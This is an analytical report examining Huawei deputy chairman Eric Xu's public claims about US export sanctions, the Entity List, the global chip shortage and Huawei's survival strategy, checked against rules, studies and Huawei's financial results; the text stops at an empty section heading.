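# Eric Xu's public statements on US sanctions, the Entity List and Huawei's survival

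## Who Eric Xu is and what the US restrictions did

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is a deputy chairman of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, and one of its rotating chairmen. Between 2019 and 2024 he spoke publicly several times about the US export restrictions on the company. His main claims were that the sanctions harm the whole semiconductor industry, that Huawei can survive under them, and that China's chip industry will be "reborn" under the pressure.

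Xu joined Huawei in 1993. He ran its wireless network product line and later served as rotating CEO, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for his 2025 term as rotating chair. He also led HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, from 2008 until Jeffery Gao replaced him as its chairman, Gizmochina reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Xu's statements about how the restrictions affected Huawei's chips therefore concern a unit he had led for more than a decade.

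The rotating chairman heads the board of directors and its executive committee for six months. Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* (2019) calls the person on duty "the company's top leader" for that period. In April 2026, Wang Tao (David Wang) joined the group that shares the job when he replaced Hu Houkun (Ken Hu) as vice chairman, according to Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026). Xu took over from Wang as rotating chairman on 1 October 2026 for a term that runs to the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*.

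### The Entity List and the reasons for it

The first restriction took effect on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, put Huawei on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed organisations with goods and technology covered by US export rules. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, and set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications, meaning that officials start from a refusal. A committee from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

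The legal standard for listing a company is much lower than for a criminal conviction. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In Huawei's case, the Bureau cited a 13-count indictment in a federal court in New York. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly supplied goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a licence, and that the company and its affiliates had tried to deceive and obstruct US authorities. The Bureau also listed the affiliates because it expected that Huawei would otherwise buy through them.

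These allegations concerned Iran. The Bureau's explanation did not mention spying through telecoms networks, although that fear was central to the public argument about Huawei's 5G equipment. Fuller (2021), in a study of China's response to the sanctions, thinks the fear was still the underlying motive, because the US military did not want its overseas operations to depend on networks that the Chinese state might have compromised. The evidence for the spying charge was also disputed. Aaron Shum, a security analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, remarked in IT World Canada's *Huawei chairman says ‘survival is the keyword’ for the company right now* that Washington had yet to produce hard evidence of Huawei technology compromising government data.

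The Bureau eased the restrictions almost immediately with a temporary general licence, which allowed some dealings with Huawei without individual applications. The licence initially ran for 90 days, and the government had renewed it five times by mid-May 2020, according to Barrett (2020), in *Huawei says “survival” is primary focus*. Its main purpose was to protect Huawei's customers. Companies could keep existing networks running and supply software updates for phones already in use, while network operators looked for other suppliers. One trade group estimated that up to a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment. The licence gave Huawei no general right to buy American chips for new products, and the government let it expire in August 2020, keeping only a narrow permission for security research.

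### Two phone chips under three sets of rules

The effect of each round of restrictions is easiest to follow with two example chips. HiSilicon designs the first, and TSMC makes it. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. The second is a ready-made phone chip from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for sale to many phone makers and also relies on foundries to make them.

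Under the 2019 listing, Huawei could still buy both. US export rules applied to products made outside the United States in two main cases. The first was when controlled US parts or technology made up too much of a product's value, with a usual threshold of 25 per cent for goods going to China. The second was when a product fell under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. In 2019 that rule covered only certain sensitive categories, which did not include ordinary phone chips made in Taiwan. Fuller points out that even an American company, Qualcomm, could design a chip entirely in the United States, have TSMC make it, and lawfully sell it to Huawei.

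According to Fuller, officials had drawn the wrong lesson from ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei. US export controls had threatened ZTE's survival in 2018, but ZTE depended heavily on American chips and had little ability to design its own, while Huawei had its chip-design arm, HiSilicon. The 2019 listing did more harm on the software side. Huawei's phones lost Google's app store, and HiSilicon faced losing American EDA tools, the software used to design chips, once its existing licences ran out. Three suppliers whose technology is largely American held 73 per cent of the world market for these tools in 2018. But TSMC could still produce the designs HiSilicon had already finished, so Fuller expected the real damage to Huawei's 5G equipment to be at least two years away.

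The second round of restrictions cut off Huawei's chip supply from TSMC. In its May 2020 announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the Commerce Department complained that Huawei was using US software to design chips and then commissioning foundries abroad to make them on US equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei and HiSilicon of exploiting the rules. The complaint is odd in one respect, because the department's own 2019 rule had not blocked that supply.

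From 15 May 2020 the foreign direct product rule had a special version for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The text in the Federal Register (2020) has two parts. The first covers chip designs that Huawei or HiSilicon produces with specified US technology or software, such as EDA tools. The second covers the chips themselves, and it applies when three conditions hold together:

- a listed Huawei company produced or developed the design;
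- equipment essential to production, testing machines included, is itself a product of specified US technology or software;
- the supplier knows that the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The HiSilicon chip met all three, so TSMC now needed a licence to deliver it. A grace period let TSMC finish chips already in production before 15 May if it shipped them before 14 September 2020. Barrett cites a Nikkei Asian Review report that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, within days.

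The MediaTek chip did not meet the first condition because MediaTek had designed it for the general market, so Huawei could have replaced its own chips with purchased ones. The third round, effective 17 August 2020, removed that option. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) dropped the condition about who had designed the chip, so the control applied to production "no matter from whose design". A supplier now needed a licence if it knew that the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to the sale as buyer, recipient or end user.

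| Supply to Huawei | Before 15 May 2020 | 15 May to 16 August 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon design, TSMC production | Lawful without a licence | Licence needed, except for chips already in production | Licence needed; grace period ends 14 September |
| MediaTek design, foundry production | Lawful without a licence | Lawful without a licence | Licence needed |

Ross justified the August change in the Commerce Department's press release (2020) by saying that Huawei had worked through third parties to get US technology and wanted advanced chips to serve the Chinese Communist Party's policy objectives. The Bureau also gave a commercial reason. Public comments on the May rule had shown that foreign companies could sell products to Huawei that their American competitors could not, which the Bureau called an uneven playing field. By then, the case against Huawei rested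 less on the Iran charges than on its efforts to obtain chips at all.

The rule also covered companies early in the supply chain. In December 2020 the Bureau explained that a company selling a wafer, the silicon disc that carries unfinished chips, needs a licence if it knows that the finished chip is for Huawei. According to the law firm Covington's summary of that guidance, *Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau had not applied this broad version of the rule to any other company on the Entity List. The Bureau added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list that month on easier terms.

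### The opening for 4G

The August rule allowed suppliers to apply for licences. Officials would judge applications case by case for foreign-made items that could support telecoms equipment and devices only below the 5G level, but the presumption of denial still applied to everything else. MediaTek therefore had some chance of a licence for a 4G chip but very little for a 5G one. Qualcomm confirmed in November 2020 that it had received a licence covering some 4G products. Such licences let Huawei keep selling phones, but with an older generation of mobile technology than its competitors offered.

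The Bureau refused to loosen the rule. One industry association asked it to exempt chips made with much older processes, of 28 nanometres and above, which the association considered far less important for security. The Bureau replied that it needed to review every transaction. Another commenter suggested that if the goal was to stop Huawei designing its own chips, Washington should let American companies sell it ordinary ones instead. The Bureau replied that the presumption of denial covered American and foreign products alike.

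In April 2021, Xu said the United States had imposed "three sanctions" on Huawei in two years. He did not list them, but the US decisions of May 2019, May 2020 and August 2020 fit the count.

### When Xu spoke, and what the records are worth

Xu's main statements on the subject come from six occasions, and it matters which rules were in force at each.

- February 2019: a roundtable with UK journalists, three months before the Entity List decision.
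- 31 December 2019: a written New Year message, during his turn of October 2019 to March 2020. Huawei was on the list, but TSMC could still make its chips.
- March 2020: the briefing on the 2019 annual report, where he warned of Chinese retaliation. The second round came less than two months later.
- 12 April 2021: the analyst summit, Huawei's yearly spring meeting for industry and financial analysts. All three rounds were in force.
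- March 2023: the briefing on the 2022 annual report, at the end of a turn that had begun the previous October, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure*.
- April 2024: the analyst summit again, early in the turn that ended when Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer, succeeded him that October, as told in Reuters' *Huawei’s Meng Wanzhou takes over as rotating chairperson*.

Xu did not speak at the summits of 2019 and 2020, and he told the 2021 audience that he had not come for two years. At the May 2020 summit, three days after the Commerce Department announced the second round of restrictions, Guo Ping said in answer to a journalist's question that survival was "the key word". This is one of the best-known lines about Huawei and the sanctions, and it is sometimes attributed to Xu. The mistake is easy to make because Guo was also a rotating chairman, so a headline that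 gives only the title could mean either man. Xu had also called survival the company's first priority in his New Year message less than five months earlier.

Records of what Xu said vary in quality. Huawei's own transcripts are usually the fullest, but the company edits them and decides what to publish. Press reports are independent of Huawei, but they are selective and often quote an interpreter's English rather than Xu's Chinese. Even Guo's short sentence appears in two versions, though the difference doesn't change the meaning: Barrett has "key word" and IT World Canada has "keyword".

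Other sources are less reliable. A long third-party transcript of the 2021 summit, which Huawei (2021) streamed online, appears to follow the live interpretation and contains plain errors. For example, it has Xu discussing "appliance bandwidth" where the context calls for uplink bandwidth, the speed at which devices send data. The same website's short profile of Xu reports that he said the sanctions could trigger a new global economic crisis, but omits the words that directly follow in the transcript, "Who knows, right?" The omission makes what may have been a passing speculation read like a confident forecast. An argument that depends on a single word or on the strength of a prediction therefore needs the longest available version of the passage, preferably in Chinese.

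## Xu's claim that the sanctions harm the whole industry

Even before the Entity List decision, Xu objected on the industry's behalf to US pressure. At his roundtable with UK journalists on 13 February 2019, a reporter asked about remarks by Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, on Chinese companies and 5G. Xu answered that Washington was using a "national machine" against a company "as small as a sesame seed", according to Huawei's published transcript. Huawei was in fact a large company, with expected revenue of more than 100 billion dollars for 2018.

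Xu's argument about the industry concerned technical standards. None of the main makers of 5G equipment was American, and Chinese and European companies had worked towards a single worldwide standard to lower costs for everyone. Xu thought politicians who turned 5G into an ideological dispute were working against this, and that engineers would always prefer one standard.

Xu also said that a US ban on Huawei's equipment would have no major effect, because the company had virtually no business in the United States. That was a fair answer to a question about sales, but the Entity List affected Huawei's purchases, where it had much more to lose. Ken Hu, another deputy chairman, told Fortune (2019) that before the listing Huawei had bought 11 billion dollars of American goods a year. Its total spending on supplies was about 70 billion dollars a year.

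### The retaliation warning of March 2020

Xu's next warning, at the briefing of 31 March 2020, was much sharper. A reporter asked about news that the White House might stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. According to the transcript from Huawei (2020), Xu replied that the Chinese government would not watch Huawei be "slaughtered on the chopping board". He said China could ban 5G chips made by US companies, along with the phones, base stations and other devices that used them, and cite the same cyber security concerns that the United States raised about Huawei. If the United States changed the foreign direct product rule and China retaliated, he said, it would open "Pandora's box" and harm the whole industry, not only Huawei.

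Xu's prediction sounds firmer in some translations than in others. In Huawei's version, he asks why such a ban would not be possible. In TechNode's, he asks why the Chinese government wouldn't impose one, which sounds more like an expectation. *China's Huawei warns more US pressure may spur retaliation* (McDonald, 2020) has him begin with "I think". Xu was speaking as a company executive and credited part of the argument to a China Daily article published two days earlier, so his remarks are better read as a warning in line with Chinese state media than as inside knowledge of a government decision.

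The United States changed the rule less than seven weeks later, but China did not impose the ban on American 5G chips. Chinese brands were still launching 5G phones with Qualcomm chips in late 2025. China gave itself legal powers to retaliate and later used them, mostly in response to other US measures.

| Date | What China did | Likeness to the ban Xu described |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2020 | Issued rules for an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies | A legal power only; the first companies it listed, in February 2023, were two US arms makers |
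| 10 June 2021 | Passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | A legal power only |
| 21 May 2023 | Told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, a US maker of memory chips, on security grounds | Close, but narrower |
| 1 August 2023 | Began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Low: it restricted Chinese exports |
| 3 December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; in November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 | Low: it restricted Chinese exports |
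| 4 April 2025 | Began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals, in response to US tariffs | Low: it restricted Chinese exports |
| 31 July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip for AI | Partial: the same security argument, but no ban at that point |

The Micron decision comes closest to Xu's description because China cited security to keep American chips out of Chinese equipment. But it came three years after the change to the foundry rules, and ordinary phone and computer makers could still buy from Micron. It also followed the much broader US chip controls of October 2022, so the treatment of Huawei was probably not the main trigger.

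The controls on metals look less like Xu's ban but fit his wider point better, since electronics makers in many countries depend on these materials. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, came closer to describing the form retaliation took, warning that China might restrict rare earths and other critical inputs, such as germanium. Xu was right that Beijing would eventually retaliate against US technology companies, but it did very little on the occasion he was talking about.

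### The cost to American suppliers

At the same briefing, a reporter from the Chinese news site Guancha asked what tighter rules would do to the US chip industry. Xu referred the reporter to a Boston Consulting Group study and pointed out that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, had commissioned it.

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020) puts American companies' share of the world chip market at 48 per cent in 2018. Their high sales fund research, which leads to better chips and more sales. If they lost their Chinese customers, this process would run in reverse.

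The study modelled two cases. If the restrictions of early 2020 stayed in place, US companies would lose 8 percentage points of market share and 16 per cent of their revenue within three to five years. If Washington banned all chip sales to Chinese customers, US companies would lose 18 points of share and 37 per cent of revenue. Part of the loss in the first case comes from companies that were not on the Entity List but were expected to drop American suppliers as a precaution. Xu later made a similar argument about broken trust.

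However, the first case assumes that all US chip sales to listed companies stop, and a figure Xu himself gave suggests otherwise. He said that Huawei had spent 18.7 billion dollars with US companies in 2019, TechNode reported. If that figure covers the same kinds of purchases as Hu's 11 billion, Huawei's American purchases rose by 70 per cent in the year of the listing. Stockpiling probably explains part of the increase, and the 2019 rules still allowed many sales of American companies' foreign-made products. The figure therefore shows how loose the first round of sanctions was, but it is little evidence of the effect of the later rounds.

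The sales figures from that period are hard to interpret because the slowdown began before the listing. Varas and Varadarajan report that median revenue at the top US chip companies fell by 4 to 9 per cent in each of the three quarters after the listing. But growth had already slowed from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent by late 2018, after the first tariffs of the trade war. The listing may have made the decline worse.

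A later study for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found little lasting harm from the three rounds of sanctions. In *Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019–2020)*, Fairman, O'Saben and colleagues (2022) compared the revenue of the US suppliers most exposed to Huawei. Only NeoPhotonics, which had earned almost half of its revenue from Huawei, suffered a loss that showed in its overall results. This is evidence against general damage, but it doesn't rule out lost sales, because demand for chips was booming in 2020 and 2021 and a supplier could lose Huawei's orders and still grow.

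The predicted fall in market share did not happen either. US companies still had about half of world chip sales in 2023, according to the trade association's own figures. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) reports that their share of chip design revenue fell from over 50 per cent in 2015 to 46 per cent in 2020, but most of that period came before the sanctions. The study's second case, a full break with the Chinese market, remains untested. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, still treats such a break as hypothetical and describes the actual controls as limited.

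Suppliers outside the United States lost business too. Xu told Huawei's 2021 analyst summit that the company's purchases from Japanese companies had fallen from about $10 billion in 2019 to $8 billion in 2020, according to the event transcript. He called it unfair that a Japanese company should need Washington's approval to sell a chip to Huawei.

Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, gave Washington's answer in an April 2023 speech on China policy, saying that the United States would not compromise on its security concerns even when they forced trade-offs with its economic interests. This does not contradict Xu, because it accepts economic harm as worth the gain in security. Fairman and colleagues lend the position some support, since they found severe damage to Huawei but little visible harm to its American suppliers. However, weakening Huawei does not necessarily make the United States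 safer, and any gain in safety is much harder to measure than the damage to Huawei.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

By April 2021 Xu could draw a new argument from a worldwide chip shortage. In his speech to the analyst summit, published as *Moving Forward Through Times of Uncertainty* (Xu, 2021), he first asked the audience to imagine that global cooperation had ended and every region had built its own complete chip supply chain. Citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, he said this would require at least 1 trillion dollars of extra investment at the start and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent.

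Both numbers are in the report, which Varas and colleagues wrote for the association and Boston Consulting Group. The detailed estimate of the investment is 900 billion to 1.225 trillion dollars, so "at least" 1 trillion slightly overstates the lower end, though the report's summary uses the same wording. The range depends mainly on whether each region has one domestic supplier for each activity or three. Running the separate supply chains would cost another 45 to 125 billion dollars a year, in an industry that made 126 billion in profit in 2019. The price increase of 35 to 65 per cent assumes that chip companies pass on the whole cost to their customers.

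Xu quoted the figures correctly and presented the scenario as hypothetical. But he went straight on to the price rises that foundries were announcing at the time and then to the damage done by US sanctions, which makes the estimate sound like the cost of the sanctions. The estimate is for the cost of complete self-sufficiency in every region, from design software to packaging, which Varas and colleagues consider more a theoretical idea than a goal that any government could reach. The sanctions did encourage governments to spend more on domestic chip production, and Xu mentioned a joint declaration by 17 European countries in December 2020, but that spending fell far short of the scenario he had cited.

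### Did the sanctions cause the chip shortage?

Xu blamed the chip shortage on the three rounds of sanctions, which he said had destroyed trust in the supply chain. He said other companies, especially Chinese ones, feared they could be next, and some that had never stocked chips now held enough for three months, six months or longer. In his account, the industry had spent years learning to work with almost no inventory, so it could not meet this sudden extra demand, and chips ran short everywhere.

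The two English versions of the speech differ on how much the sanctions contributed to the global shortage. In the text he published, Xu calls the shortage "a direct result of US actions against Huawei". According to the live interpretation of the Huawei event, he made a claim that is much easier to defend, that the stockpiling had "added to" the shortage and that the sanctions were the main reason for the stockpiling.

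The best support for Xu's claim came from TSMC, which could see its customers' orders. Bloomberg's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021) reported that about two weeks before Xu's speech, the company's chairman, Mark Liu, said uncertainty between the United States and China had led some companies to double their orders. Others had rushed to fill the gap that Huawei left in the phone market. Xu did not mention this second effect, but it also follows from the sanctions, because if several phone makers each order enough chips to win the same customers, their total orders exceed what they can sell. Three days after the speech, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also linked stockpiling to geopolitical tensions, and the South China Morning Post's *TSMC chief blames geopolitical tensions for chip shortage* noted the similarity to Xu's argument.

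But Liu said that the pandemic, as well as the sanctions, had caused double booking, and that double booking was only part of the reason for the shortage, according to the Taipei Times (2021). He also blamed the faster shift to digital technology during the pandemic, Robotics & Automation News (2021) reported. Carmakers had made their own position worse by cancelling chip orders in spring 2020, when car sales collapsed. By the time buyers returned, the foundries had promised much of their capacity to electronics companies. Even the report that Xu cited for his cost estimates lists physical causes: two fires at a Taiwanese plant that made parts for chip packaging, power failures in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip factory.

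The US government reached a similar view after a survey that drew more than 150 responses from chip makers and buyers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) describes a "perfect storm" of rising demand, pandemic shutdowns, accidents and bad weather. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. Factories had been running at more than 90 per cent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. The department did not mention its own sanctions, though it had little reason to, and it was using the results to argue for 52 billion dollars in subsidies for American chip production.

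The survey's inventory figures are compatible with Xu's claim. Among the buyers who responded, the median stock of the hardest-to-find chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021, so these companies were clearly not holding six months of supply. investingLive (2022) reported that the department had found no evidence of hoarding, but the department's published summary of the results contains no such finding. Low stocks at American car and medical device makers do not show that Chinese electronics companies had low stocks too, and hoarding by one group could have caused shortages at another.

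A bigger problem for Xu's account is that the worst shortages involved old and simple chips, such as microcontrollers made with 40 to 250 nanometre processes, while the rules against Huawei most affected advanced chips from TSMC. The listing of SMIC in December 2020 is a more plausible link, because SMIC made many older chips and its customers had reason to order elsewhere in case its production suffered. Xu did refer to US actions against "other companies", but he built his argument around Huawei.

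TSMC's account makes it likely that the shortage would have been milder without the sanctions, so they were probably one cause. The evidence suggests they did not account for most of it. Demand had risen sharply, factories were almost full, and fires and shutdowns were reducing supply. Liu insisted that total capacity exceeded real demand, which would mean hoarding played a larger role than the Commerce Department allowed. The chip market's turn from shortage to surplus in 2022 partly supports his view, although demand for phones and computers also fell that year. But Liu attributed the excess orders to the pandemic as well as to the conflict between Washington and Beijing, and Huawei was only one part of that conflict.

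## Xu's claim that Huawei can survive on the Entity List

Xu was less certain about Huawei's future than about the harm to the industry. At first he said the company would have to fight to survive. In 2021 he said for the first time that he was confident it would.

Xu told employees in his New Year message for 2020 that "survival will be our first priority", as DW reported on 31 December 2019 in *Huawei stresses 'survival' as US sanctions bite*. In the full message, *Forging Ahead to Survive and Thrive*, he also said that Huawei would stay on the Entity List in 2020. He called the US campaign "strategic and long-term" and told staff to give up unrealistic hopes.

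Huawei was not close to collapse at the time. Xu estimated 2019 revenue at more than 850 billion yuan, up about 18 per cent from 2018, and TSMC was still making Huawei's chips. His talk of survival was partly a warning about sanctions and partly a way to push employees harder. In the same message, he announced that Huawei would remove the worst-performing 10 per cent of its managers every year and merge or shrink weak teams, and he called the US campaign "a great opportunity" to build up some muscle.

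By March 2020 Xu's goal sounded more modest. He hoped that Huawei would "still be standing" a year later, when its next annual report was due, according to Huawei's transcript (2020). He expected 2020 to be harder than 2019 because the company would spend the whole year on the Entity List. In 2019 it had grown fast for months before the listing and had large stocks to draw on afterwards. If Washington cut off TSMC, he said, Huawei could still buy chips from Samsung, MediaTek or the Chinese designer Spreadtrum. Less than five months later, the August 2020 rule blocked most such purchases.

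Huawei did publish its next annual report. At its analyst summit in April 2021, a journalist reminded Xu of his earlier remark. He answered that the target for the year was "to continue to survive", but that he was now "quite confident" the company could. He said the three rounds of sanctions had taken up most of 2019 and 2020, and that Huawei now needed time to work out how to live better.

Another questioner asked whether the new Biden administration might change things. Xu said he had "no expectation at all" that the US government would take Huawei off the list, so the company had designed its strategy for a long stay. That strategy would still work if Huawei were removed, but relying on removal would leave the company in extreme difficulty if it never happened. Removal required a unanimous vote, which supported his caution.

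In August 2021, Xu described Huawei's goal for the next five years as "to survive, and to do so sustainably" in comments released with the company's half-year results (Huawei, 2021). By March 2023 the goal had become "sustainable survival and development". In the transcript *Huawei 2022 Annual Report Press Conference* (2023), Xu said that to survive, Huawei had to keep its operations running and its products competitive. He thought Huawei could hold its position "for the foreseeable future", but said that without access to advanced processes it had to keep looking for other ways to improve its products.

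### The loss of Google's services

The 2019 listing reduced Huawei's revenue even before the chip rules changed. Phones it launched after 16 May 2019 could not come with Google Mobile Services, the package of Google apps that includes its app store. Buyers outside China, unlike Chinese customers, were not used to phones without Google. At the March 2020 briefing, Xu said that the lack of Google services had left Huawei's consumer revenue outside China at least 10 billion dollars short in 2019. That is about 8 per cent of the company's total revenue for the year.

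Xu did not say what he was measuring the shortfall against. According to DW, Huawei missed its original forecast for total sales by only about $4 billion, so stronger sales elsewhere probably made up for much of the loss.

Huawei built its own replacement for Google's services, Huawei Mobile Services, with an app store called AppGallery. Xu wanted Google to offer its apps there, as it does in Apple's store, but Huawei couldn't control whether Google did so. He told the 2021 summit that by the end of 2020 Huawei Mobile Services had more than 120,000 apps and was the third-largest system of its kind in the world. The number of apps is weak evidence that foreign buyers had accepted phones without Google, because a few missing apps can matter more to them than thousands of available ones.

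Huawei also lost network customers because of the campaign against it. Xu named Optus and VHA in Australia, TDC in Denmark and Telia in Norway as operators that had used Huawei's earlier equipment but did not choose Huawei for 5G, or dropped it in some regions. He said their reasons varied. Huawei's revenue from 5G equipment was just over 3 billion dollars in 2019, so the immediate loss was small, but most operators had yet to build their 5G networks.

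### Buying time

Xu compared Huawei to a battered aircraft with holes that its engineers had to patch. When a reporter asked in March 2020 why profit growth had slowed, he said that many suppliers had suddenly stopped delivering and the company had to spend more on research and rebuild its supply chain. Much of this work was finding substitute parts and redesigning circuit boards to fit them.

Huawei also bought parts in advance. Its operating cash flow, the cash its normal business brought in, fell from 91.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.2 billion in 2020, although net profit rose slightly. Xu told the 2021 summit that "larger-scale stockpiling" explained the drop. Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* partly supports this. It shows that changes in operating assets and liabilities absorbed 62.5 billion yuan of cash in 2020, but that figure includes unpaid bills as well as inventory.

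The company then had to make its stocks last. Xu said they were enough for business customers such as network operators, but not for very long. Huawei would take "a more focused approach" to regions and customers so that it could survive longer, which in practice meant rationing. Phone buyers seem to have been the lowest priority, as Huawei's smartphone sales fell by more than 47 per cent in the first half of 2021, according to a Financial Times report in IEEE ComSoc's *FT* (2021).

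Huawei meant the stocks to last until suppliers could offer it chips that complied with US rules or fell outside them. Xu expected demand to lead suppliers to offer such chips. He said Huawei had been the world's third-largest chip buyer, after Apple and Samsung, and that other worried Chinese companies would want the same chips. "I believe that day will come," he said, without giving a date. Huawei could control how fast it used its stocks, but not when new suppliers would be ready or whether Washington would tighten the rules again.

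At the end of 2021 Huawei still held inventories and related contract costs of 161.3 billion yuan, only 4 per cent less than a year earlier, even though revenue had fallen by 29 per cent. So Huawei had not simply used up its stockpile. But the total includes finished goods and ordinary materials and does not show how many advanced chips were left.

### Products that need fewer advanced chips

For the longer term, Xu wanted to change what Huawei sold. He set out three directions at the 2021 summit.

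- **Software.** Better software could make products competitive with less powerful chips, and Huawei wanted more of its revenue to come from software and services, especially cloud computing. It had approved a five-year, 2-billion-dollar programme to improve its software in November 2018, before the Entity List decision.
- **Products that can use older chips.** Xu's examples were new uses for Huawei's optical technology, such as laser headlights, displays on car windscreens and sensors made from optical fibre.
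- **Cars.** Huawei would not make its own, but would sell components and self-driving software to manufacturers. It planned to spend more than 1 billion dollars on research for this business in 2021.

Xu considered cars the biggest opportunity of the next decade. He said China was a market of 30 million vehicles a year, and even 10,000 yuan from each would make a big enough business. That comes to 300 billion yuan a year, almost half of Huawei's total revenue in 2021, but only if every vehicle sold in China contains Huawei's products. Huawei's actual car revenue rose from 2.1 billion yuan in 2022 to 45 billion in 2025, according to its annual results, but was still only 5 per cent of its total revenue.

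The wider range of products helped in the worst years. In 2022, revenue from consumer devices fell by 29 billion yuan, while revenue from the enterprise business, which sells to companies and public bodies, rose by 31 billion. But the later recovery came mainly from devices, the kind of product Xu had wanted Huawei to rely on less. Huawei's annual revenue grew by 239 billion yuan between 2022 and 2025, and the consumer business contributed 130 billion of that, about three times as much as cars. Its phones had returned to the market with advanced chips made in China. Outside sales of cloud computing, which was central to Xu's software plan, fell by 3.5 per cent in 2025.

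### The backup programme

Xu said at the March 2023 briefing that Huawei had begun preparing in 2012 for supply problems. The company called this programme its "spare tire" or Plan B, and it became public only after the 2019 listing. It was meant to ensure that no Huawei product depended on a single country or supplier.

Xu brought up the date again when a Bloomberg reporter asked about a claim by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that the company had replaced 13,000 components and redesigned around 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Xu suggested that Ren had misremembered, saying, "I think it's at least 10 years."

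The correction makes the achievement less spectacular but easier to believe. If the work took ten years rather than three, Huawei survived partly because it had started long before the sanctions. That head start would be hard to repeat, so Huawei may not be able to respond to new restrictions as quickly as the three-year figure suggested.

Other remarks suggest that much of the work still happened after 2019. Xu said in 2020 that the sudden loss of suppliers forced Huawei to rebuild its supply chain, which would hardly have been necessary if the backups had been ready. At the 2023 briefing, Meng Wanzhou (Sabrina Meng) said the company's heavy research spending had made it possible to replace components and redesign boards. Most likely, the programme gave Huawei some substitutes and experience in 2019, and the sanctions then forced the company to work much faster. Neither man's figure measures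 how well the replacements performed. Xu admitted in 2023 that "there are still gaps" in this work, including in its long-term sustainability.

### "Out of crisis mode"

Meng told the same briefing that Huawei had pulled itself out of "crisis mode" in 2022, repeating almost word for word a passage Xu had written three months earlier. In his New Year message of 30 December 2022, *Forging Ahead and Rising Above Challenges to Ensure Sustainable Survival*, Xu wrote that "we successfully pulled ourselves out of crisis mode". He called US restrictions "our new normal" and said the company was "back to business as usual".

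The South China Morning Post translated the phrase as "war mode", which emphasizes how the company had been run more than how much danger it was in. This translation fits the rest of the message better, because Xu clearly did not think Huawei's future was secure. He called 2023 a crucial year and ended by asking employees to work for "long-term, sustainable survival".

The table shows Huawei's results in billions of yuan. Revenue, profit and cash flow come from the five-year summaries in its 2022 and 2025 results, and the 2024 research figure comes from Quartr's *Huawei (HUAWEI) investor relations material* (2025).

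| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 | 131.7 | 91.4 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 | 141.9 | 35.2 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 | 142.7 | 59.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 | 161.5 | 17.8 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 | 164.7 | 69.8 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 | 179.7 | 88.4 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 | 192.3 | 127.4 |

Huawei's record profit in 2021 is misleading because it included money from asset sales. Li (2022), in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop*, reports that these sales brought in 57.4 billion yuan that year. The total covers xFusion, an information technology business, and Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in late 2020 because of the restrictions. Li gives no separate figure for Honor.

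These sales made up most of the 60.8 billion yuan that Huawei recorded as "other income". Without other income, operating profit fell roughly 16 per cent, from 72 billion yuan in 2020 to about 61 billion in 2021, while the published operating profit rose by 67 per cent. Operating profit without other income still rose as a share of revenue, from about 8 to 9.5 per cent. This is consistent with Huawei's statement, reported in Pocketnow's *HUAWEI posts record-high profits for 2021 as revenue continues to drop*, that the profit margin of its main business had improved even without the gains.

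Xu declared the crisis over at the end of 2022, the weakest year in the table. Revenue was 28 per cent below its 2020 level, and profit and cash flow were at their lowest. Meng called the net profit margin of 5.5 per cent a low point in Huawei's history and blamed lower operating profit and higher research spending, which had reached a quarter of revenue. Xu based his claim of a return to normal on revenue, which had stopped falling and matched the company's forecast, and on a slower decline in devices. Later results show that 2022 was the low point, but little in the accounts showed this in December 2022.

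### How far Huawei has recovered

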